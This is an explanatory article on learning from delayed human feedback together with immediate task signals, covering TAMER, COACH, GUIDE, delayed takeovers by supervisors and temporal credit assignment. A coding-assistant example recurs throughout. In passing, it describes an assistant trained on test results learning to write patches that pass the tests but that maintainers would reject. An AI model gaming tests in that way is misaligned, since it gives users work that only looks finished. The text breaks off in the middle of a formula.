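# Learning from delayed human feedback alongside immediate task signals

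## Two signals about the same behaviour that arrive at different times

Machine-learning systems that act, such as programs that write software, recommend podcasts or steer robots, improve by using evidence about how well their past actions worked. This evidence often includes both an *immediate task signal*, such as a passed test, a higher score or a user's click, and evaluations from people. An evaluation is *delayed human feedback* if it reaches the system only after the system has acted again or its developers have updated it. The two signals can conflict, even for the same behaviour, and the system has only the task signal until the feedback arrives.

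Suppose a coding assistant working on an open-source project reads a bug report, edits some files and submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers (the people who control the code) may merge or reject. The project's automated tests finish within a minute, and the maintainers decide after 14 days, which is slow by current standards. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents, with median decision times ranging from under an hour for OpenAI's Codex to 13 hours for Copilot. The averages were much longer, about 19 hours for Codex and more than 80 for Copilot, so some requests must have waited many days. Another 6.9% were still open when data collection ended.

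### The vocabulary of learning from reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with acting for reward, describes such a system in steps. The *state* $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$: for the assistant, the bug report and the files as they now stand. The *action* $a_t$ is what the learner does next, such as editing a line or running a command. Its *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which it chooses, written as the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* $r_t$ is the number that the action earns. The learner tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

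$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that comes 100 steps later adds about 0.37 to the return. The *value function* $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the learner first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

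Some problems need less machinery. Suppose the assistant can answer each bug with either a minimal fix or a broader rewrite, and the choice has no effect on the next bug. This is a *bandit problem*: repeated choice among options in which the learner sees the result of the chosen option only. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) points out that the simple version assumes the reward arrives before the next choice, which fails in clinical trials, where a response may take months. The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the total reward lost by comparison with always choosing the best single option. If option $a$ pays $\mu_a$ on average and the best option pays $\mu^*$, the regret after $T$ choices is

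$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}$$

If the maintainers merge 45% of minimal fixes and 30% of rewrites, every rewrite adds 0.15 to the regret.

Nobody can write down a formula for what the maintainers want. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe the usual workaround in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. The learner has no access to the true reward $r(s,a)$, so it fits an estimate $\hat{r}(s,a)$, the *reward model*, to people's evaluations and looks for the policy that maximises the estimate. They add that a true reward may not exist where judgements are subjective and inconsistent. This probably applies, at least in part, to taste in code.

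### Three delays that share one name

Writers on learning use "delay" for three different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A task reward can come many steps after the action that earned it. Suppose the assistant opens the right file at step 5 and the tests pass at step 105. The test result arrives as soon as there is a finished patch to test, but the difficulty is *credit assignment*, deciding which of the hundred or so actions to reinforce and by how much. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of an agent that must pick up a key long before it reaches the door that the key opens. The survey also warns against confusing delayed rewards with sparse ones. When rewards are delayed, actions may still produce outcomes all the time, only later, whereas when rewards are sparse, hardly any action changes the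 outcome.

With *reporting latency*, the outcome exists and someone could judge it, but the judgement has not reached the learner. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, model this by letting the feedback on episode $k$ (one complete attempt at a task) arrive at the end of episode $k + d^k$. The delay affects what the learner knows, but not how its policy runs. Their definition of regret adds up how much worse each episode's policy was than the best fixed policy, and does not include $d^k$. The delay does harm only indirectly, through the policies the learner picks before the feedback arrives. A learner should therefore not discount a good verdict for being 14 days late, because the discount factor counts steps inside the task and the patch is as good as it was on the day the assistant submitted it.

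Another delay is *maturity lag*, the time before the outcome exists, which extra reviewers cannot shorten. *Delayed Feedback in Generalised Linear Bandits Revisited* (2022) describes the reward for long-term measures of success as "not observable or even defined immediately".

Maturity lag and reporting latency often occur together. Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays*, give them separate symbols: $T_1$ for the time until an event happens and $T_2$ for the further time until someone reports it. The observer waits $T_1 + T_2$ and learns how the total divides only when the report comes in. Until then there is silence, and, leaving aside people who drop out of observation, the probability of silence up to time $y$ is

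$$P(\text{no report by } y) = S_1(y) + \int_0^y f_1(t)\, S_2(y-t)\, dt$$

Here $S_1(y)$ is the chance that the event has not yet happened. The integral is the chance that it happened at some earlier time $t$, with density $f_1(t)$, and that the report takes longer than the $y-t$ that has passed since then. Until the report arrives, an observer cannot tell these two cases apart. Epidemiologists regularly face this problem. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) gives the example of infections that have occurred in a region but that nobody has reported yet, so the latest count is incomplete.

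A trainer watching a simulated robot might press a button half a second after a bad move. The move is already over and visible, so the delay is only the trainer's reaction time, which *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) puts at typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. This delay matters more when the agent acts quickly. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) tested TAMER, a method for training an agent from a person's approval alone, on two games. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece a second, so a button press clearly referred to the last piece. In Mountain Car, where a car rocks back and forth to build up speed for a hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds and could take three more actions in half a second.

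The pull request belongs in the same category, though it looks very different. The patch is complete on the day the assistant submits it, and an available maintainer could judge it then. The two-week wait is reporting latency, which the project could cut by finding more reviewers. But the maintainers also care whether the patch causes trouble in a release next spring. That outcome has its own maturity lag, so even a verdict on day 14 can come too early to reflect it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance problems that coding agents fixed, cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug-fix requests in which merging was a weak indicator of the code's later quality.

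Suppose a program recommends a drug to prevent heart disease, and success means that the patient is free of the disease a year later. No doctor could report the result on the first day. If the disease sets in at month five and the patient's next appointment is in month twelve, the wait consists of five months of maturity lag and seven of reporting latency. Such latency is routine in medicine, where, as *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, the response to a treatment is not observed until the next scheduled visit. More frequent visits would shorten the reporting latency but not the maturity lag. If the program also adjusts the dose every month, several recommendations share one outcome, which brings back the problem of credit assignment.

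### Which signal comes first

In early work on interactive training, human feedback was quick and the task reward was slow to become informative, the reverse of what the phrase "delayed human feedback" suggests. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, called human reward "trivially delayed", since it took only as long as a trainer needed to assess the behaviour and press a key. Their Mountain Car task gave −1 for every step until the car reached the goal, so the rewards distinguished good pushes from bad ones only through the length of the whole episode. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, built the same contrast into a small maze. The agent lost 0.01 per step and gained 1 at the goal, with up to 1,000 steps allowed. A simulated observer marked moves as good or bad, at most two steps late, according to whether they brought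 the agent closer to the goal.

The trainers in such experiments could respond quickly because they were forecasting. Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer has a model of the behaviour's long-term effects in mind, so each button press already includes a guess about the outcome. That assumption is reasonable for a maze the trainer can see whole, but much less so for a change spread over a dozen source files. Their 2009 paper listed tasks with delayed results among those for which the method might need modification.

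In deployed systems the order is usually reversed, because a machine runs the tests at once, while a reviewer has to find time to read the code. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) studies the audio service Spotify, where the slow signal is how much a listener engages with a recommended show over the following 60 days, rather than an explicit verdict.

Their paper describes a choice between fast and slow rewards. Rewards available before the next user arrives favour very short-term goals, such as clicks. Engagement over 60 days is closer to what the company wants, but no such data exist for a show released last week. The coding assistant's developers face the same choice. If they train it on test results alone, it learns within hours, but it may learn to write patches that pass the tests but that no maintainer would want. If they wait for verdicts, the assistant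 will submit 280 pull requests, at 20 a day, before the first verdict arrives. It has no reason yet to prefer minimal fixes to rewrites, so it might submit 140 of each, with an expected 21 fewer merges than if all 280 were minimal fixes. The developers may also have updated the assistant in the meantime, in which case the verdicts describe an older version, a mismatch known as *staleness*.

The remaining option is to combine the signals by acting on the fast one at first and correcting course as the slow one comes in. Zhang and colleagues built a version of this, which treats early listening as a *surrogate* (an early measurement that helps predict a later outcome) and revises its prediction of the 60-day figure as each day's data arrive. In a live comparison on Spotify, it did significantly better than a system without the partial information. How well this approach works depends on how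 reliable each signal is, and arrival time is a poor guide to reliability.

### Speed, noise and bias

*Speed* is how soon a signal arrives. *Noise* is how much it would vary across repeated evaluations of the same behaviour. *Bias* is a systematic gap between the signal's average and the quantity of interest. These properties are separate, so delaying a test report by two weeks would make it slower without changing its noise or bias.

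METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured both signals in a setting close to the running example. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. Most of the patches had passed a coding benchmark's automated tests. After adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR found that the rate at which they would merge the patches was about 24 percentage points below the rate at which the patches passed the tests. Some rejected patches had poor code quality, some broke other code, and some did not fix the bug. If the maintainers' decision is the goal, this gap is the bias of the test results, which are the fast signal.

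The adjustment came from a check on the slower signal, the maintainers' reviews. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. Some of the shortfall may not be due to chance, since the reviewers were looking at old issues without their usual automated checks. Still, they rated the average human patch about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about minor changes.

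Human verdicts can be biased too, depending on what a learner takes them to mean. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 717 pull requests by coding agents and found that 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. Workflow constraints explained 31.2%, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Any number of those unexplained rejections could also be agent failures, so the true share of failures may lie anywhere between about 36% and 69%. Even at 69%, a learner that treats every rejection as evidence of bad code will underrate its own work.

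The practical difference between noise and bias is that more data cure only noise. If a signal has bias $b$ and each observation has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ independent observations has

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose that a maintainer picked at random would merge 36% of the assistant's patches, that 60% pass the tests, and that the reviews are unbiased. The percentages are invented, but the gap between them is the one METR found. Each review has variance $0.36 \times 0.64 \approx 0.23$, so the average of four reviews has a typical error of 24 percentage points. The average of a thousand test results also has a typical error of 24 points, nearly all of it bias. Four reviews are therefore as informative about the merge rate as a thousand tests. A fifth review would reduce the error, but another thousand tests would barely change it.

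Bias does less harm when the learner only has to choose between options. If the tests overrate minimal fixes and rewrites by the same 24 points, the difference between the two scores is still correct, and the learner can pick the better option long before a maintainer reviews either. Bias does more harm when it differs between options. METR found OpenAI's GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in its sample. The tests did not detect this weakness, so ranking the models by test results alone could put them in the wrong order. Training on test results can also make the bias differ between options within a single system, because it favours whatever raises the pass rate, including habits that maintainers dislike but the tests don't detect.

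## Working out which action a late human response refers to

By the time someone watching a robot presses a key to give feedback, the robot has moved on, so the learner must work out which of its recent actions the person meant. This problem is *attribution under reaction lag*. It is a small version of credit assignment, because the action is usually from the last few seconds rather than anywhere in the task's history. The problem doesn't arise for a maintainer's verdict on a pull request, which may come two weeks late but is attached to the patch it refers to. Bandit learners can face the same problem over longer periods if late rewards aren't linked to the choices that earned them.

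### TAMER's density over the delay

Knox and Stone treated the delay as a random quantity with a known distribution. They assumed that each press refers to exactly one state and action, which they admitted would sometimes be wrong. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density that a person responds $x$ seconds after the event. They always set it to zero below 0.2 seconds, since nobody reacts faster than that. If a step began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, the step's *credit* is the probability that the trainer meant it:

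$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

The credits of all the steps add up to 1.

In the Mountain Car experiment, steps lasted about 150 milliseconds and $f$ was uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, so each 0.1 seconds in that range carries a credit of 0.25. Suppose the trainer presses the key just as a step ends. That step covers the last 0.15 seconds, which is too recent for a reaction, so it gets 0. The step before it runs from 0.15 to 0.3 seconds ago. Only the 0.1 seconds from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds ago fall within the range, so it gets 0.25. The two steps before that fall entirely within the range and get 0.375 each. If the trainer presses the key halfway through a step, the credits from newest to oldest are 0, 0.0625, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.1875.

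The learner then fits a model of the trainer's approval. Each step has a list of features $\phi_i$ describing its state and action, and the model predicts approval as a weighted sum of them, $\hat{H} = w \cdot \phi$. When a press of value $h$ arrives, the learner averages the features of the recent steps by credit, compares its prediction for that average with $h$, and corrects the weights:

$$\bar{\phi} = \sum_i c_i \phi_i, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(h - w \cdot \bar{\phi})\,\bar{\phi}$$

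Here $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose each of the four steps above has its own feature, all weights start at zero, and $\eta$ is 0.2. A press worth +1 then raises the four weights by 0, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075. At every step the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The learner leaves the weights unchanged when the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer may just have stopped watching.

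The trainer meant at most one of those steps, so most of the credit from any single press goes to the wrong steps. This does little harm if the neighbouring actions vary, because a good action receives credit whenever the trainer praises it, while the actions around it receive praise on some occasions and blame on others. In Mountain Car, neighbouring actions are also often the same push repeated, so an error of one step rarely matters. It probably matters most when the car reverses direction, and the agent has to learn the timing of those reversals.

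Nine people trained Tetris agents. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines a game by the third game. Knox and Stone listed four earlier learning methods for comparison. By the third game, one of these had reached 5 lines and the rest about zero. Some did much better after thousands of games, and the best, a genetic algorithm, reached 586,103 lines. These results are good evidence that people can train an agent quickly, but they don't show how well delayed feedback can be matched to actions, because the Tetris agent acted slowly enough to do without a delay density.

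Mountain Car, a fast task, did need the delay density. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learned from the task reward alone. One version was tuned to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. The human-trained agents beat the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and then roughly matched it. Results varied a lot between trainers. The best five trainers' agents stayed ahead of both versions, while the worst five trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. TAMER with a delay density therefore works on a fast task, but the comparison doesn't show how much the density contributed, because it didn't include a TAMER agent without one.

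### Longer windows, fading traces and a constant shift

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that learns from screen images, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. They still used a delay density but made it uniform from 0.2 to 4 seconds, so at about 20 frames a second, one press applies to about 76 frames. Because people respond only about once every 25 steps, the learner stores every press with its frames and trains on them repeatedly.

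They also changed the error that the learner tries to reduce. TAMER asks only that the credit-weighted total over the window match the press. Deep TAMER asks each step in the window to match it separately:

$$\text{TAMER: } \Big(h - \sum_i c_i \hat{H}(s_i,a_i)\Big)^2 \qquad \text{Deep TAMER: } \sum_i c_i\,\big(\hat{H}(s_i,a_i) - h\big)^2$$

Suppose a trainer always praises move A (+1), always scolds move C (−1) and has no opinion of move B. B shares the credit equally with A in nine presses out of ten and with C in the tenth. Under Deep TAMER's rule, B's score settles at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, almost as high as A's score of 1. Under TAMER's rule, with all scores starting at zero, A ends at 2, B at 0 and C at −2, which fits every press exactly. Warnell and colleagues preferred Deep TAMER's rule because they thought trainers mean to comment on individual actions, which it reflects more closely. Their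 experiment can't show which rule is better, because the TAMER agent also had a simple linear model that probably could not cope with screen images. That agent learned nothing useful in the 15 minutes allowed, and Deep TAMER did far better.

In a smaller comparison, nine people trained Deep TAMER agents with the wide uniform window, and eight used the gamma density that Knox and Stone had suggested, which has most of its weight below one second. The wide window gave better results, probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell and so pressed 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The gamma density assigns only about 1% of its credit to that interval, while the uniform window assigns more than half. Most of this wait was a short maturity lag, since the pins had not yet fallen, so human reaction times would not have predicted it.

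With a wide window, the learner has to compare many presses to find the decisive frames, because most of the 76 show a ball rolling down the lane. This is fairly easy in Bowling because a roll contains few decisions. In a game where the player steers constantly, a four-second window would mix dozens of real choices.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduced a method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which has no model of the trainer's approval. Each response adjusts the policy directly, through an *eligibility trace*: a running record of the changes that would make recent actions more likely, in which older entries fade. With policy parameters $\theta$, feedback $f$, learning rate $\alpha$, decay $\lambda$ and a fixed delay of $d$ steps, the learner computes at each step

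$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The researchers used it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set $d$ to 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds, so that the trace excludes actions too recent for a human to have reacted to. With $\lambda = 0.95$, an action then loses half its weight every 0.45 seconds. The trainer also had a button worth +4 that used $\lambda = 0.9999$, with which an action takes almost four minutes to lose half its weight. Since each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, that button rewarded nearly everything the robot had done so far.

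The second button lets a person reward a whole sequence of actions, which TAMER's single-target assumption rules out. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lure it to a cylinder and pressed +4 to reinforce the entire trip. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. A TAMER agent with a window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds failed at this, as the researchers expected, because its window was too short to reward the whole trip. COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. However, one of the co-authors did all the training, and the researchers describe the results as qualitative. COACH also shifts the work of attribution to the trainer, who must choose a button according to how far back the praise should apply.

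TAMER treats a response as a fixed score for an action, whereas COACH treats it as an estimate of the *advantage*, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, or how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour. Evidence for COACH's interpretation comes from an experiment in which online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares. In the last round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout path, and participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 among people who had previously watched the dog behave badly, −18.3 among those who had seen it take the same path, and −10.8 among those who had seen it take the best one. A late response therefore depends on what the trainer had recently seen as well as on the action. If the learner has changed since the action, even a correctly attributed response may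 have the wrong sign for its current policy.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to neural networks by computing traces over stored windows of experience, sampled at random, instead of keeping one continuous trace.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, tried to avoid the problem by collecting feedback continuously. The trainer moves a mouse over a scale and the system records a value at every step, so there are no isolated presses to interpret. If people respond with a constant delay, the learner can shift the whole record back by that amount and use each value, alongside the task's own reward, as a reward for the step it now lines up with. After trying the games themselves, the researchers chose a shift of 2 seconds for a version of Bowling and 1 second for two maze games. They used these shifts for 50 recruits who had no training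 in the tasks.

After ten minutes of such guidance and ten more of automated feedback from a model of the trainer, success rates in the maze games were up to 30% higher than those of the same learning algorithm without people. GUIDE also beat an improved Deep TAMER in these games by up to 40 percentage points. But GUIDE also learned from the task reward, and Deep TAMER did not, so this gap is weak evidence for using a constant delay. One delay may not suit everybody. In the hide-and-seek maze, people with quicker reflexes trained better agents, and the researchers thought this was probably because the quicker people's feedback lined up better with the actions.

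Feedback can be hard to interpret even when each response is matched to the right action. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalysed the data from those 50 people and found that similar behaviour got very different values at different times, which they attributed to standards that shift during training. They therefore compared only moments within the same five seconds, when a trainer's standard has had little time to change. Ten consecutive clips give 45 such comparisons, and the method treats differences below 5% of the scale as ties. When the feedback was good, a reward model trained this way outperformed one trained on the raw values.

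### When the assumed delay is wrong

All these methods need an estimate of the lag, and a modest error can give all the credit to the wrong actions. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) measured a reaction delay of about 660 milliseconds in a control task. With TAMER's uniform density from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, an event 660 milliseconds before the feedback gets no credit, and the steps after it share all of it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment in which a small change to the assumed timing distribution had a large effect on performance.

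The delay may also depend on what the person is judging. Knox and Stone cite a study of response times by William Hockley, in which people took longer when they had more items to search. If trainers likewise take longer to judge difficult moves, a learner that uses the same delay density for every move will tend to attach those judgements to the moves that came next. This error is a bias, as defined in the previous section, so more presses won't remove it. It would also mainly affect feedback on difficult moves, where human judgement is probably most useful.

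Emotion researchers have measured this lag because they ask people to rate recordings continuously while listening. Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, trained a network to predict such ratings from speech while learning the raters' delays. The network needed at least 8 shifts to predict how excited a speaker seemed and 16 to predict how positive, whereas one would have been enough if the delay were constant. Shifts longer than 7.5 seconds did not help. Passages with laughter needed shorter shifts than other speech, which fits the idea that people respond sooner to obvious events. The extra shifts might have helped partly by making the model more flexible, but the laughter result is harder to explain that way.

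Evidence also supports the simpler approach of assuming a constant delay. *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022) cites earlier work on emotion ratings in which a constant offset usually did as well as a fitted delay model. In the 2022 study, 48 people held down a key whenever they perceived someone laughing. Everyone's clips included the same six, in which the researchers had already marked when laughter began and ended. The researchers used these clips to calculate each person's average delay, then subtracted it from that person's other labels. A robot's trainer could similarly respond to a minute of staged mistakes at the start to measure their average delay. This would correct for a trainer who is generally slow, but not for the extra delay when a moment is hard to judge.

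Arakawa and colleagues tested what happens when a learner has the wrong delay distribution or none. Their method, DQN-TAMER, learns separate estimates of human approval and task reward and combines them when it chooses an action. In their maze, the simulated observer's response came 0, 1 or 2 steps late with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, but DQN-TAMER used a probability of one third for each delay.

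A short calculation shows why ignoring the delay is worse than getting it somewhat wrong. Suppose the observer judges every move, and the learner assigns each response to the latest one. The label that a move receives is then a judgement of that move 30% of the time, of the previous move 60% of the time and of the one before that 10% of the time. If the agent steps away from the goal and then back, the step back will usually receive the criticism meant for the step away. Now suppose the learner spreads each response evenly over the last three moves. In each move's label, the judgement of that move then has a weight of 0.33, the judgement of the next move 0.30 and that of the previous move 0.23, while judgements of two other moves share the remaining 0.13. The label mixes judgements of several moves, but the move's own judgement counts most. Dividing each response according to the true probabilities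 would raise that weight to 0.46.

The experimental results were consistent with this. When human responses came immediately, adding them directly to the task reward made the agent learn faster than it did from the task reward alone. When the responses were delayed, the agent did about as well as one with no human help. DQN-TAMER did best of the four methods compared, even though its probabilities were wrong. Arakawa and colleagues warn that ignoring delay can make human feedback harmful, but in this maze experiment the feedback only stopped helping.

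The test was also easy, because the true and assumed delays covered the same three steps and the right action therefore always got some credit. That would not hold for a person who took five steps to respond. The simulated observer's delay also did not depend on how difficult the move was. The only demonstration with a real person used a toy car and did not compare different delays. Such gaps are common in this field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of reinforcement learning from human preferences between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than the authors.

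### Supervisors who take over late

People who supervise a robot often take the controls as well as approving or disapproving of what it does. In *human-gated imitation learning*, an expert watches the robot act, takes over when it goes wrong and hands back control once it is safe. The learner then trains on what the expert did. The takeover also implies a judgement of the robot's earlier actions, but it is unclear how far back that judgement applies.

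*Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) labeled the moments just before a takeover "pre-interventions" and treated them as lower-quality data. This rule works if experts step in promptly. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied what happens when they don't. Their example is a vehicle that drifts off its path while the expert waits until it is about to hit a tree. From the recorded correction, the vehicle learns how to avoid a tree at the last moment but not how to stay on the path, so it will drift again and the expert will have to step in again.

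They model the expert as someone who tolerates errors up to a limit. Every action has a cost $c^*(s,a)$ that the expert has in mind, and the expert takes over when the total cost of the last $w$ steps, for example 30, exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

An attentive expert has a low $\alpha$, while one who is distracted or has come to trust the robot has a high $\alpha$ and steps in late. A single very bad action can exceed the threshold immediately.

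The learner does not know the costs, but it can compare stretches of behaviour. Suppose stretch $i$ led to a takeover at threshold $\alpha_i$, stretch $j$ passed without one at threshold $\alpha_j$, and $\alpha_i \ge \alpha_j$. Then $i$ must have cost more than $j$, because its cost was above $\alpha_i$ and the cost of $j$ was at most $\alpha_j$. If $\alpha_i$ is lower than $\alpha_j$, the comparison proves nothing, because a distracted expert may have let something worse go by. The learner fits a cost function $c$ to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into the probability that one item ranks above another:

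$$P(i \text{ costs more than } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C_i - C_j)}}$$

Here $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the total costs that $c$ assigns to the two stretches. As in TAMER's regression, only the total for a window has a label. Each action's share comes from comparing many windows, so an action that often appears before takeovers and rarely elsewhere gets a high cost.

The comparisons alone did not determine the costs precisely enough, so the researchers added random noise to the expert's recorded actions and trained the model to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. The policy then learns to copy the expert wherever the expert was in control and to keep its predicted cost low everywhere else. This teaches it to avoid situations that need a recovery, even though the expert's recorded actions show only recoveries.

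The expert supplies $\alpha$ by rating each takeover afterwards on a four-point scale. A 1 means the robot had made a minor mistake, a 2 means it would have crashed within ten steps or had gone seriously wrong in some other way, a 3 means it needed help immediately, and a 4 means help came too late. Zhu and colleagues argue that people usually know in hindsight how late they were, even if they can't say by how many seconds.

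Human experts supervised three simulated driving tasks. On a busy four-lane highway, 34% of the new method's drives ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger, the standard method, which only copies the expert's corrections. The new method travelled 928 units and HG-DAgger 510. An earlier method that learns from when experts take over, but assumes they do so without delay, failed on every drive. At a roundabout, the new method completed the task 72% of the time and HG-DAgger 61%. At an intersection, their completion rates were about equal (51% and 52%), but the new method failed in 40% of attempts and HG-DAgger in 45%.

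The highway was the most favourable of these tasks because the robot drove so badly at first that the experts took over more than 2,200 times. When the researchers replaced the experts' ratings with the rough target threshold set in advance, the highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%.

The driving tasks show that the new method handles late takeovers better, but every method learned from the same late data, so the results don't show how much harm the lateness does. To measure that, Zhu and colleagues used a simulated humanoid robot and varied the delay while keeping the amount of data equal. HG-DAgger's average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. With long delays the new method scored 3,863, recovering a little over 60% of the loss. The humanoid is too hard for people to control, so the expert was a program that took over according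 to exactly the threshold rule that the method assumes. The direct evidence that delay does harm and the estimate of how much the method can recover both depend on this simulated expert.

Real takeovers seem to fit the idea of accumulating error fairly well. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and the robot made less progress just before they stepped in than at other times. They were reacting to a stalled robot, and a stall need not result from any single action. In the threshold model, Zhu and colleagues count every action by the expert as optimal, but in the *Q-OIL* study the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A learner that copies every takeover will therefore also copy many actions that were no improvement.

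## Environment rewards that come many steps after the action

When the coding assistant's tests pass at step 105, any earlier action may have contributed, so a window of a few seconds, like TAMER's, would miss most of those actions. Standard algorithms either pass the reward back to earlier actions gradually or credit all the episode's actions at once. More recent algorithms estimate which actions changed the likely result.

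### How far a reward travels in one episode

*Temporal-difference learning* corrects each estimate by comparing it with the next one. After every action, the learner computes the error $\delta_t$ and moves its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t), \qquad Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Suppose an episode always consists of the same ten actions, and the only reward is 1 after the tenth. All estimates start at zero, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5 and there is no discounting. In the first episode, each of the first nine actions leads to a step that the learner still values at zero, so only the tenth estimate changes, rising to 0.5. In the second episode, the ninth estimate rises to 0.25 because the step after it now has some value. The first action's estimate stays at zero until the tenth episode, when it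 rises to 0.001. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this first correction shrinks exponentially with the number of steps between the action and the reward. Later corrections are larger, and after 19 episodes the first action's estimate reaches 0.5, half its true value.

The learner could instead use the *Monte Carlo* method, which waits for the end of the episode and moves every estimate towards the return that followed. In the chain, this raises all ten estimates to 0.5 after one episode. The method is unbiased but noisy, because the return also depends on chance events after the action. Suppose that opening the right file adds 1 to the return on average, and that each of the 100 later steps adds independent random variation with a variance of 1. The learner would need 800 episodes with each choice to reduce the typical error in its comparison to half the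 size of the effect. Temporal-difference learning avoids most of this noise by using a stored estimate for everything after the next action, but that estimate is biased until the reward has propagated back to it.

An *eligibility trace*, which COACH applies to a trainer's feedback, is a compromise between the two. The learner keeps a number $e$ for every state and action, raises it by 1 at each visit and lets it fade by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ at every step. Each error then corrects all recent estimates in proportion to their traces:

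$$e_t(s,a) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s,a) + \mathbf{1}\{(s,a)=(s_t,a_t)\}, \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s,a)$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes traces as a continuum, with one-step learning at $\lambda = 0$ and behaviour close to Monte Carlo as $\lambda$ approaches 1. After one episode of the chain, the estimates are:

| Method | Action 1 | Action 5 | Action 9 | Action 10 |
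|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step temporal difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trace with $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A trace works well over ten steps but poorly over a hundred. With $\lambda = 0.9$, an action 100 steps before the reward gets about 0.00003 of the last action's credit. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.99 increases this to 0.37 but brings back much of the noise. Credit also fades at the same rate whatever the actions were. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) criticises discounting for favouring actions close to the reward whether or not they mattered, and this criticism applies equally to traces.

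### Paying each step the change in prediction

*Return decomposition* tries to credit the actions that changed the expected result, wherever they fall in the episode. In RUDDER, the method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced, a network predicts the final return after every step. Each step then earns the change in the prediction. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, and $R$ is the return that finally arrives, the new rewards are

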